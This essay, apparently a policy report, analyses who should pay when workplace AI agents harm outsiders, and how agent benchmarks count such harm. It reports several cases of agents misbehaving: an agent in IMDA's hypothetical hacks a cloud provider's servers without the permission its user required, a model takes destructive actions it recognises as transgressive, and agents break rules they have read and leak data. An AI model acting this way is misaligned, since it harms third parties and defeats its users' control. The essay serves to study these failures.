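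The result also depends on how much harm a misdirected email does, and €3,000 is a lot for an ordinary letter. If the harm were €250, the amount assumed for each broker's client whose health details stayed private, the check would prevent about €0.23 of harm and would not be worth making, even for a business that paid for all the harm. If the harm were €1,000, the amount assumed for clients whose health details were exposed, the check would prevent €0.90 of harm and be worth making, but a business would make it only if it had to pay for at least 56% of the harm. A business that paid the full cost would check the sensitive emails and send the rest unchecked, which seems about right.

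### Could the outsiders pay for the check themselves?

Economists traditionally followed Arthur Pigou in arguing that a business should pay for its externalities. If a factory's smoke damages the neighbourhood, its owner should compensate the neighbours, pay a tax or move. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that protecting one party harms the other. A confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed a doctor next door, but silencing it would have harmed the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, whoever caused it.

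Coase also argued that liability doesn't affect what gets produced if people can bargain for free. Suppose a rancher's third steer would destroy an extra $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it still costs him $3. He makes the same decision either way, though the law affects how much money each of them ends up with.

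By the same reasoning, a client would pay the business up to €2.70 for a recipient check that costs €0.50, so the business would make the check even if nobody could sue it. But the client doesn't know the agent's error rate, may not know that the business uses an agent, and would have to negotiate with every company that holds their data. Coase accepted that bargaining is often too expensive, and that legal rights then affect what businesses produce. He also warned that regulation is costly and that doing nothing is sometimes best.

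### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Calabresi (1970) argued in *The Costs of Accidents* that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important work on tort theory in fifty years. The term "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, comes from the book.

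The outsider is almost never the party that can prevent a workplace agent's mistake at the lowest cost. The vendor may well be. If a vendor spends €20,000 on building an automatic recipient check, and its customers send a million emails in the first year, the check costs €0.02 per email instead of €0.50. But the deployer knows things the vendor doesn't, such as which letters contain health details and which two tenants share a surname.

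Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest that when nobody is sure who could avoid the harm most cheaply, the law should put the cost on the party that can most easily correct a wrong choice by bargaining. Deployers and vendors already have contracts with each other, so either could do this more easily than an outsider. A large bank that has to compensate its customers can insist that its vendor supply a check against mistakes, but a broker with 400 clients has to accept the vendor's standard terms, including the cap on liability.

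For a mass-market agent, this is a reason to make the vendor pay at least part of the cost. The vendor could switch the check on by default and charge more to customers who turn it off. The argument is weaker if the deployer built the agent or heavily altered it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

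### Does strict liability prevent more mistakes than negligence?

Strict liability, unlike negligence, makes a business pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that both rules can lead to proper care, at least if courts know what proper care is and every victim gets full compensation. A business would make the recipient check under negligence because a careful business owes nothing, and under strict liability because the check costs €0.50 and saves an average of €2.70 in compensation.

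The rules differ in how much of the activity they encourage. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who take due care don't pay under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Similarly, suppose a marketing email is worth €0.60 to the business that sends it. After paying for the check, the business makes €0.10, so under negligence it sends the email. But the email still causes €0.30 of expected harm to outsiders, so overall it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the business would lose €0.20 on the email, so it wouldn't send it.

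This matters for agents because they make it so easy to send messages. A clerk who sends 1,000 letters a year and misdirects 0.1% of them makes one mistake. An agent with one-tenth the error rate makes two if it sends 20,000.

Customers can protect themselves by avoiding careless businesses only if they know how risky each business is. In Shavell's example, diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, so a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, and all restaurants take too little care. A broker that pays for a recipient check has the same problem, because few clients would learn about it.

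Shavell's comparison deliberately leaves out the cost of running the legal system and assumes that courts can identify due care. Dropping the assumption about due care favours strict liability. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a crane operator, where it would be hard to produce evidence that the operator clearly needed a newer crane. An outsider would have much the same difficulty showing that a business needed a different model or a clearer instruction to its agent.

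### Victims who never claim and businesses that cannot pay

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish two reasons why businesses pay too little: some can't afford the damages, and others never get caught. Economists had tended to treat these as the same problem, but with AI agents the second is probably much more common, because so many victims never learn of the mistake.

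Strict liability doesn't help people who don't know they have a claim. Suppose 40% of people harmed by misdirected emails find out, half of those claim, 60% of claimants can prove carelessness, and awards cover 80% of the harm. A careless business then pays for 9.6% of the harm it causes. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, so if all of them win, the share rises to 16%.

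The table shows how much the check would save the business per email, with the harm again at €3,000. A business that makes the check is assumed to owe nothing under negligence but still to pay for the remaining mistakes under strict liability.

| Victims who find out | Saving under negligence | Saving under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | €0.29 | €0.43 |
| 60% | €0.43 | €0.65 |

Only the last figure is more than the €0.50 that the check costs. On these assumptions, making the check worthwhile for a business takes both strict liability and better notice to victims. Real shares could be higher or lower, and strict liability might also persuade more people to claim, since their cases would be cheaper to bring. Still, a law that changes only what claimants have to prove may do less than its supporters hope, because it doesn't address victims who never claim.

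Businesses that can't pay are a simpler problem. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 of assets treats a possible $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. If a start-up has €20,000 and one faulty mailing could cause €145,000 of harm, it can pay for at most about 14% of that harm, even if every victim sues and wins.

Shavell finds that this weakens strict liability more than negligence. A poor business that takes proper care escapes negligence claims, whereas under strict liability care only makes a claim less likely. The recipient check, for example, becomes worthwhile at an internalised share of 16.7% under negligence and 18.5% under strict liability.

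### Alice's midnight booking

IMDA's discussion paper of May 2026 applies both rules to a hypothetical accident. Company Y supplies a personal assistant agent that can use a web browser. Alice, a private customer, lets the agent read a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. She tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

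Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is unexpectedly down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document and hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack prolongs the outage and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action that called for Alice's permission. But she was asleep, and the class might have filled up before she woke.

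Under a negligence rule, it is hard to find anyone clearly at fault. Alice had told the agent to ask first, and watching it constantly would be a heavy burden for someone who bought an assistant to save effort. The browser tool worked correctly. Z had industry-standard security, though the group wondered whether companies in Z's position should now take precautions specifically against agents. Y and the model developer could perhaps have done more to test whether the agent followed instructions. But safeguards for general-purpose agents still have gaps, and the group accepted that the accident might have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Even a careless company could argue that it should not be liable for a hack, which the paper calls arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" from everyday errands. Z and its customers might therefore receive no compensation.

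Under the form of strict liability that the group discussed, victims could claim from any of several companies that the law would name in advance, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. The company that paid could then recover part of the money from the others, according to how much control each had. The companies would still have a long technical argument about who was responsible, but victims would no longer have to wait for it to end.

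Alice isn't a business, so the case has no deployer. If a letting agency had instructed the agent instead, the agency would probably be one of the companies the victims could sue. Under negligence, a court would also hold the agency to a higher standard than the "reasonable non-technical user" standard the group proposed for Alice.

### Where the working group divided

Most members thought existing common law could deal with many accidents involving agents. They disagreed about whether strict liability was suitable for the rest. Part of the dispute was over *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868 in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from the case, a landowner can be liable without fault if something dangerous escapes from their land. Some members thought this was a useful analogy for an agent that does something unexpected, while others didn't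 want to class agents as dangerous things.

Shavell argues that strict liability can reduce risk significantly only where an activity remains dangerous even when people take care. Using an agent to book meeting rooms hardly meets that condition, but using one to send out medical records might. This suggests applying strict liability to particular uses of agents rather than to agents in general.

Members who favoured strict liability stressed that victims would get compensation without having to find the fault in an opaque system's training, design or set-up. There may be less drastic ways to achieve this. Lior points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer, without examining the software, that somebody was at fault. A court could draw the same inference from 400 wrong attachments, but could hardly do so from a single one.

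*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to prove fault. Courts would examine an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care, then trace these to the people who made the relevant choices. An agent that could send medical letters without a recipient check would score badly on safeguards. This approach might work well in a large case, but collecting and interpreting the evidence could easily cost more than a €3,000 claim is worth.

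The main objection to strict liability was that it could expose companies to open-ended claims and so keep useful products off the market. IMDA's paper notes that an agent's harm may spread more widely and less predictably than harm from a hazardous activity or a defective product. This worry is serious for an agent with free use of the web but less so for one that sends renewal statements, because the broker knows how many clients it has and what the statements contain. Some businesses ought to give up some uses of agents, such as the marketing email that does more harm than good, but strict liability might make them give up good uses too. If a clinic's reminders save patients from missing treatment, most of the benefit goes to the patients, so a clinic that had to pay for every mistake might send too few.

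Another objection was that strict liability treats companies that invest in testing and safeguards the same as those that don't. Some members replied that a careful company still chose to release an agent it knew to be unpredictable. The recipient check suggests a better answer: the rule treats both companies the same after a mistake, but the careful one pays less overall because it makes fewer mistakes. If two businesses each send 10,000 emails and every victim claims in full, the one with the check would make a tenth as many mistakes and expect to pay €3,000 in damages, compared with €30,000 for the one without it.

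Members also worried that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. If the careless user is also the victim, the law can keep a defence of contributory negligence. Shavell finds that this defence gives victims a reason to take care under strict liability. It wouldn't help against Alice, because her agent harmed other people. A company that paid them would need a right to recover a share from her if she had been careless. This is less of a problem in a workplace, because the user's employer could be one of the companies liable from the start.

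### Options in between

The group also discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, to dealings between businesses and consumers, or to victims within one or two "hops" of the accident. If a hop means a step in the chain of events, a one-hop limit could cover Z, whose servers the agent hacked, but exclude the people whose documents then became public. Those people had even less chance than Z to protect themselves.

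A cap on the amount is easier to apply, but it can undermine prevention. Dari Mattiacci (2003) explains that a legal cap gives a business the same reason to take too little care as a lack of money does. With a cap of €300 per misdirected email, the business in the example would pay at most 10% of the harm and skip the check. A cap of €600 would be just enough to make it do the check if every victim claimed and won. If only half did, the cap would have to be over €1,100.

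The effect of a cap depends on the kind of precaution, as Dari Mattiacci also notes. Suppose the business could cut the harm from a misdirected letter from €3,000 to €1,000 by leaving out health details. With damages capped at €600, it would pay €600 either way, so leaving out the details would save it nothing in damages. It would still have some reason to send fewer letters to the wrong address.

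The law could presume fault instead of removing the need for it, so the business would have to prove that it had been careful. This makes sense where the business holds the evidence, such as the agent's instructions and logs, and it rewards businesses for keeping good records. But a careful business would still not pay for the mistakes that happen despite its care, so it could keep sending marketing emails that do more harm than good.

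Presumptions could also settle which company is responsible when several agents work together. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a chain in which one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. A deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan suggests that the law require a log of every handover. Another option in the post is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. With that presumption, an outsider would at least know which company to sue first.

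IMDA's group considered a similar rule in which one company pays the victim immediately and recovers the money from the others later. The law could choose that company for its wealth or its closeness to the accident, but these criteria may conflict. In the broker case, the broker is closest to the clients, but a large vendor could more easily pay €145,000. Compulsory insurance would reduce the conflict, because even a small broker could then afford to pay first.

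Insurance also affects how careful the business is. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to efficient care if insurers can observe precautions and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, the insured business takes no care, because its premium is the same whatever it does. An insurer could probably verify that a recipient check is switched on, but it would find it much harder to tell whether an employee reads the warnings or clicks past them.

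Even a well-informed insurer sets premiums by the claims it expects to pay, not by the total harm. For the business that sends 10,000 emails, the check costs €5,000 a year and prevents €27,000 of harm. If victims recover only 10% of their losses, the check saves the insurer €2,700 in claims, so the insurer can't offer a discount large enough to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money for successful claimants, but it would not help victims who never find out.

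A regulator could instead require a recipient check for sensitive emails, which would work even if no victim ever made a claim. But the regulator would have to know which checks are worth their cost, and Shavell notes that such a rule doesn't make businesses pay for the harm that remains.

### Where law-making stands

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Strict liability would therefore probably need legislation. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

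The EU came close to adopting a presumption. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which claimants would still have had to prove fault but could more easily have proved that it caused the harm. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a relevant duty of care, that this had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault had led to the output, unless the defendant disproved it. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only where this link was excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

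The presumption might have helped in the version of the broker case where a poor instruction raised the rate of shifted attachments from 4% to 6%. That rise is too small to prove that the instruction caused a particular error. Under the presumption, the broker would have had to pay for the tests that established the 4% figure.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it that October. The revised product liability rules remain, but they don't cover a purely financial loss or a misdirected letter. People in the EU still depend on data protection law and each country's own rules on fault and contracts in those cases.

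In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were considering a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

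Liability of this kind suits Alice's case better than the broker's. The model developer trains the model to follow instructions, so it has some control over whether an agent hacks a server instead of waiting for permission. But if a mistake in the vendor's own code shifts the attachments by one row, the model may have worked correctly, and the draft might not help the broker's clients.

Where the draft did apply, outsiders would usually gain a defendant that could afford to pay. The developer might still try to recover the money from its business customers, as some developers' contracts already allow for certain claims. If Coase's argument holds, this needn't reduce prevention as long as the two companies can bargain freely over which of them makes the checks. A small business that has to accept the developer's terms can't bargain, so it could pay for mistakes that the developer could have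 prevented more cheaply.

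## Do tests of AI agents count harm to outsiders?

A business that wants to spare its customers these mistakes needs to know which agents make fewer of them. So do insurers setting premiums and courts deciding whether a business chose its agent carefully. The obvious source is benchmarks, published tests in which researchers give several agents the same tasks and score the results. Current benchmarks record many mistakes that would hurt outsiders, but mostly score them the same as mistakes that only waste an employee's time.

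### Did the agent finish the job?

The best-known office tests score completion. In tau-bench (2024), an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and must follow the company's policy. A program then compares the final records with the correct ones. An agent that refunds €20 too little, at the customer's expense, gets the same failing score as one that refunds €20 too much, at the airline's expense. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company in which the agent deals mainly with colleagues, so it reveals little about outsiders. Lia and Dipta (2026) point out in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* that graders of this kind show whether an agent reached the intended outcome, but not why it failed.

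WorkBench goes further by counting harmful side effects, which are wrong actions such as an email to the wrong person. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on its 690 tasks, which involve a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, a project board and records of 200 customers. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and caused side effects in 26%. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused side effects in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks.

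Styles and Miller conclude that the strongest agents "now fail almost entirely in harmless ways", but their own figures suggest the opposite. Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures involved a wrong action. For GPT-4 in 2024, fewer than half of the failures did. The best agents fail far less often than they used to, but when they do fail, they usually change something they shouldn't have. (The two years are not strictly comparable, because Styles and Miller have since corrected some faulty tasks. Newer models may also have seen the tasks during training, since they have been public since 2024.)

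The wrong actions in WorkBench vary widely in importance. In one task, the user asks the agent to book a meeting with a colleague, Dmitri, if he has overdue work. He has none, but the agent books the meeting anyway. That wastes half an hour for two employees at most, yet WorkBench counts it the same as an email to the wrong customer. WorkBench also can't grade an answer that leaves the records unchanged, so it would miss a mistake like the one Air Canada's chatbot made.

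A completed task can also hide harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for a run in which the agent does what the user asked but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. The user sees that the task is done and may not look further. In Bee Cheng Hiang's mailing, too, every email went out as planned and the logs looked fine.

Lia and Dipta's own test detects some of this damage. They plant everyday problems in nine simulated apps, such as a booking that returns an error without showing whether it went through. An agent that books again without checking may buy two tickets. Errors of this kind alone made the weaker of the 16 models fail 34% of the tasks they had otherwise passed. The grader also flags irreversible effects outside the task, even when the agent passes.

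But Lia and Dipta describe the cost of these failures as the user's. The grader would record a duplicate effect whether a shop's agent pays a supplier twice or charges a customer's card twice. The shop loses money in the first case, but in the second the customer does, at least until somebody notices.

### Did the agent disclose something it shouldn't have?

Privacy tests come closer to the problem of misdirected messages. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 125 business scenarios, sorted by whether the recipient is the sender's boss, subordinate or colleague, or somebody outside the company. In each, the agent has to pass on some facts, usually four, and withhold an equal number of others.

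The models generally leaked less in external messages than in internal ones. GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 36% of its messages to a boss and 17% of its messages to an external recipient. With only about 25 scenarios for each kind of recipient, the gap for any one model could be due to chance. The models are also fairly old now. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall leak rate, 15.8%, but it passed on only 53% of the facts the recipients needed. An agent that leaves the new expiry date out of a renewal letter may protect a client's privacy but still cost the client a lot of money.

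*CI-Work* classifies leaks by who receives the information, not by who is harmed. It counts a leak as external when an agent reveals the company's lowest acceptable price during a negotiation, which harms the company, or tells a supplier about a client's illness, which harms the client. If the agent instead tells a colleague who has no reason to know about the illness, the leak counts as internal, though it still harms the client.

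In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents for privacy leaks by giving them access to the contents of several apps. Earlier privacy tests, such as PrivacyLens in 2024, mostly studied leaks from a single prompt. In one of the new scenarios, the agent must send a colleague the office supplies list without including the personal items stored beside it. Across 117 scenarios, the agents leaked something 67.9% of the time on average.

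The agents that did the tasks best did not always leak the least. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it needed to in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. These figures are useful for comparing agents but are weak evidence about ordinary office work, because the program that generated the scenarios favoured those in which trial models both did the task and leaked.

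While searching for scenarios, the program also had a language model rate the severity of each leak from 1 to 5. The published results leave out these ratings and record only whether the agent leaked, so revealing a shopping list counts as much as revealing a diagnosis. The victim is typically the agent's own user, since the secrets come from that person's calendar, notes and messages, whereas a broker's agent mostly holds other people's secrets.

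### Did the agent cause other damage?

A third group of tests checks for harmful actions of any kind. ToolEmu, an early example, used a language model to imitate the tools and their results. OpenAgentSafety used real tools in a sealed-off computer and added simulated colleagues whose wishes may conflict with the user's.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 110 ordinary office requests. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting with an employee about the employee's poor performance. The agent should book it without stating the reason in a calendar that the whole company can read. An agent passes a task only if it does nothing unsafe in any of five separate attempts, though it may stop and ask the user for a decision.

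| Model | Safe in all five attempts, all 110 tasks | Communication tasks | File tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 65.6% | 96.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | 26.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 19.7% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 4.9% | 21.4% |

The last two columns leave out requests that themselves conflicted with a rule or other limit recorded in the workplace. All four models did worse on communication than on files, and a badly judged message is more likely to harm outsiders than a badly organised folder is.

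An agent in an ordinary office should do better than this, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. The pass mark is also strict. In 30 tasks, GPT-6 Astra did something unsafe on at least one attempt, so between 30 and 150 of its 550 attempts (5% to 27%) were unsafe. In half of those tasks, the agent had found the relevant restriction in the company's records and broke it anyway. A business therefore can't assume that its agent will follow a rule just because the agent has read it.

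*BARC-Bench* scores every violation alike. The employee in the calendar example works for the business, so she is not an outsider, but the agent would have received the same score for exposing a customer's medical complaint in that way.

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's personal assistant, Fo, in a simulated world of businesses, friends and landlords who answer emails. They counted a run as keeping the user's "trust" if nothing happened that the user had not agreed to. Fo kept the user's trust in 94% of runs that contained a trap, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with only basic instructions. Each trap has a matching task in which acting is correct, so an agent can't score well overall by refusing everything.

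This definition protects outsiders only when the user's wishes happen to protect them. One trap involves a relative's diagnosis, which the agent should keep out of a message that other people will read. If the user approved the message without noticing the diagnosis, the relative would suffer just as much, but the agent would not have breached the user's trust. Fo's safeguards also sometimes deleted details that the user had wanted to share, such as travel dates, which left the recipient without information they needed but did not change any score.

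*SEAM* (2026) tests for people's safety more directly. It includes everyday hazards involving allergies, medication, pregnancy, accessibility and child safety, which the agent can recognise only by combining two harmless-looking facts. In an invented example, the agent might have to connect a guest's nut allergy in one app with a dessert order in another. A careful human assistant would notice such a hazard. A test like this could count harm to outsiders separately if its designers labelled the victim in each task as the user, a colleague or an outsider.

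Many tests instead sort harm by type. *ATBench* (2026) has separate categories for privacy, financial, physical and reputational harm, among others. Its privacy category covers both personal and organisational information, so it would include both an exposed client file and an exposed sales plan. Like IMDA's list of risks, the categories don't show who was harmed.

### What happened when the recipients were real people

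In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed six agents that could write to real people. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the gym cancellation. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own storage, an email account and access to a group chat. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

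Several of the failures affected people other than the agent's owner, who set it up and controlled it. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the text of nine unrelated ones. Another disclosed a message containing a friend's personal secret. An agent also removed people from the group chat. In a test after the two weeks, it sent its contacts a serious accusation against a named person.

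Most of these failures followed deliberate provocation, so they don't show how often an agent would make the same mistake in normal use. The closest to an unprovoked mistake was an agent's public account of its first week of emailing people, which named six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out whether such failures could happen, not to estimate how often they do.

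They argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with and who else their actions might affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently or most recently. This is a particular problem for people like Ms Novak, the letting agency's tenant, who takes no part in the conversation between the agent and the clerk. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds a similar gap in computer science, whose standard model of an agent covers the programmer or user and the agent, but not the third parties the agent deals with.

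The accusation also prompted several recipients to ask about the message within minutes, and some researchers complained about spam. Simulations usually lack such reactions. A simulated landlord may answer an email, but he doesn't lose a tenant because of a false statement, call the agency or hire a lawyer. The designers of a test therefore have to decide in advance what would count as harm, and the test doesn't record anything they overlook. Real outsiders sometimes report harms that nobody at the business had thought of.

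Many real outsiders never hear about the mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied, but the people affected were rarely notified or given a way to challenge the agent's action. A test could check for both. For example, if an agent emails someone's data to the wrong person, the test could record whether the agent admits the mistake and whether it warns the person whose data it exposed.

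### What the model developers report

AI developers publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The card's examples of such actions are unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and getting around controls.

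Outsiders should benefit from these improvements, but the categories describe the action, not who was harmed. An unauthorised transaction might take money from the business's account or from a customer's. Lost data might be a draft budget or the only record of a patient's allergy. If a new model halved the harm to businesses and left the harm to outsiders unchanged, the combined figure would still improve.

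Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that the model recognised such actions as transgressive while taking them. Fable 5 is closely related to Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since updated it.

Outsiders have particular reason to worry about harmful actions that serve the user's goals, because the user may gain from them. The gym agent removed a stranger from a waitlist to move its user up. A business has an obvious reason to complain about an agent that deletes its files, but less reason to complain about one that gets it an earlier appointment by displacing someone else. If developers rely mainly on customer complaints to find problems, they will hear more often about mistakes that harm customers than about those that benefit customers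 and harm outsiders.

### How many error-free runs are enough?

A benchmark can miss a type of mistake that an agent makes many times a year. If an agent sends 20,000 emails a year and misdirects 0.1% of them, it makes about 20 mistakes a year. A test of 100 emails would have about a 90% chance of finding none.

Suppose an agent misdirects a fraction *p* of its emails, and each email is independent of the others. The chance of sending *n* emails without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the test must be long enough that an agent with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing. That means 0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2. The agent must send 2,995 emails without an error. If the test allows one error, it needs about 4,740 emails.

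A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of error-free runs. The table gives the exact results.

| Runs without a mistake | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 117, the number of scenarios in Goel and Gurevych's test | 2.5% |
| 690, the number of tasks in WorkBench | 0.43% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Even a perfect score on WorkBench would therefore not rule out an agent that misdirects four emails in every thousand. The last row shows the error rate assumed earlier for a business that uses a recipient check. A vendor would need almost 30,000 emails without a mistake to prove a rate that low.

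Running the tests is fairly cheap. Styles and Miller estimate that Fable 5 costs at most about $0.36 per task, so 2,995 similar tasks would cost less than $1,100. Making the tasks different enough is harder. WorkBench's 690 tasks come from 69 templates with ten versions each, and an agent that misunderstands one version may well misunderstand the other nine. In that case the results are not independent, and the true error rate could be higher than the table indicates.

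A large test can also miss the mistake that matters most. The broker's agent shifted all 400 attachments because of one fault in a bulk mailing. An agent might send 2,995 separate emails correctly and still have that fault. A vendor would have to test many bulk mailings, with different client tables, to find it. If each mailing counts as one task, a mailing with one wrong attachment gets the same score as one with 400, though the second harms 400 times as many people.

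Showing that an agent is better than the clerk it replaces takes even more data. If the clerk misdirects 0.1% of emails and the agent 0.05%, a trial would need about 47,000 emails from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large bank could collect that many quickly, but a broker with 400 clients would have to rely on its vendor's figures.

### Who decides whether a mistake was serious?

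Counting rare mistakes also requires an accurate judge. In *BARC-Bench*, a language model judges whether each attempt was unsafe. This judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the 300 decisions they checked. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a model that is usually safe from one that is usually unsafe, but not to measure an error rate of 0.1%. In a test of 2,995 emails with that error rate, a judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of safe emails would raise about 30 false alarms, compared with about three real mistakes.

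People can read the flagged cases, as Olieslagers and colleagues did. Their graders flagged 43 violations by Claude Opus 5.5 in 174 runs, of which 15 were clear harms. The rest were debatable cases, grader errors or faults in the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 27 of the 48 flagged violations were clear harms. Counting only clear harms reduces Opus 5.5's rate from 25% to 9% and Sol's from 28% to 16%, which widens the gap between the two models.

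By the same count, Fo caused no clear harm in 172 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, this would show only that its rate of clear harm was below about 1.7%. The evidence is weaker because the runs came from 60 tasks, which the company repeated three times each. The people who sorted the cases also worked for the company that makes Fo.

Judges have more to disagree about when they grade severity. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates the harm an agent might cause from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means clear problems that are reversible or limited in scope, and 100 means irreversible damage or a critical security violation, such as permanent data loss. One judge might give a single misdirected insurance statement 50 because it affects one client, while another might give it 100 because nobody can undo the disclosure.

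The reviewers' own experience probably affects their grades too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers and authors were mostly researchers and engineers in a US workplace, and that people elsewhere may have different norms. Such reviewers may find it easier to judge the harm of losing a folder of code than the harm to a tenant whose neighbours learn she is behind on her rent. A benchmark's developers could ask tenants, patients and customers to grade the mistakes that would affect them, and publish those grades alongside the reviewers'.

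## Should a test weigh harm to outsiders more heavily than harm to the business?

Suppose the designers of a benchmark have labelled every mistake by who it harms and estimated each loss in euros. They still have to decide how to combine harm to the business with harm to outsiders. One way is to calculate an agent's expected harm per task:

*H*(*w*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*I*ᵢ + *w* × *E*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the agent makes mistake *i* during a task, *I*ᵢ is the internal harm from that mistake, and *E*ᵢ is the external harm. The sum covers every kind of mistake. The test multiplies external harm by the harm weight, *w*, before adding it to internal harm. At a weight of 0 the test leaves out external harm, and at 1 a euro lost by a customer counts as much as a euro lost by the business. If the business later compensates the customer, the test shouldn't add the payment to internal harm,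 because that would count the same loss twice.

Two hypothetical agents write letters for a letting agency. Agent A makes small errors in 10% of its letters, and each takes €40 of staff time to fix, which costs the agency an average of €4 per letter. It also sends 0.1% of its letters to the wrong person, which costs outsiders €3,000 each time, or an average of €3 per letter. Agent B stops more often to ask questions, so 15% of its letters take up €40 of staff time each, an average of €6 per letter. But it sends only 0.02% of its letters to the wrong person, which costs outsiders an average of €0.60 per letter.

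A looks better at a harm weight of 0.1, with a total of €4.30 to B's €6.06, but B looks better at a weight of 1, with €6.60 to A's €7.00. The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.83, where 4 + 3*w* = 6 + 0.6*w*.

### Full weight and extra weight

A business that pays for a tenth of the harm it does to outsiders in effect gives that harm a weight of 0.1. If it chooses A, it saves €1.76 and outsiders lose an extra €2.40 per letter. The broker would also have chosen A, because it paid for less than a third of the privacy harm unless every client claimed.

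The case for raising the weight on external harm to 1 is strong. A test is supposed to measure how much harm an agent does, and the harm is the same whether or not the victim sues. If a test discounted external harm by the amount that victims fail to recover, the same agent would score better in a country where people rarely go to court.

Raising the weight above 1 is a different and more controversial step. It would not change the choice between A and B, since B already has the lower total at 1. But suppose B needed €7.50 of staff time per letter instead of €6. A would then have the lower total at a weight of 1 (€7.00 against €8.10), and B would have the lower total at a weight of 2 (€8.70 against €10.00). Choosing B would mean spending an extra €3.50 of the agency's money per letter to spare outsiders €2.40 of harm.

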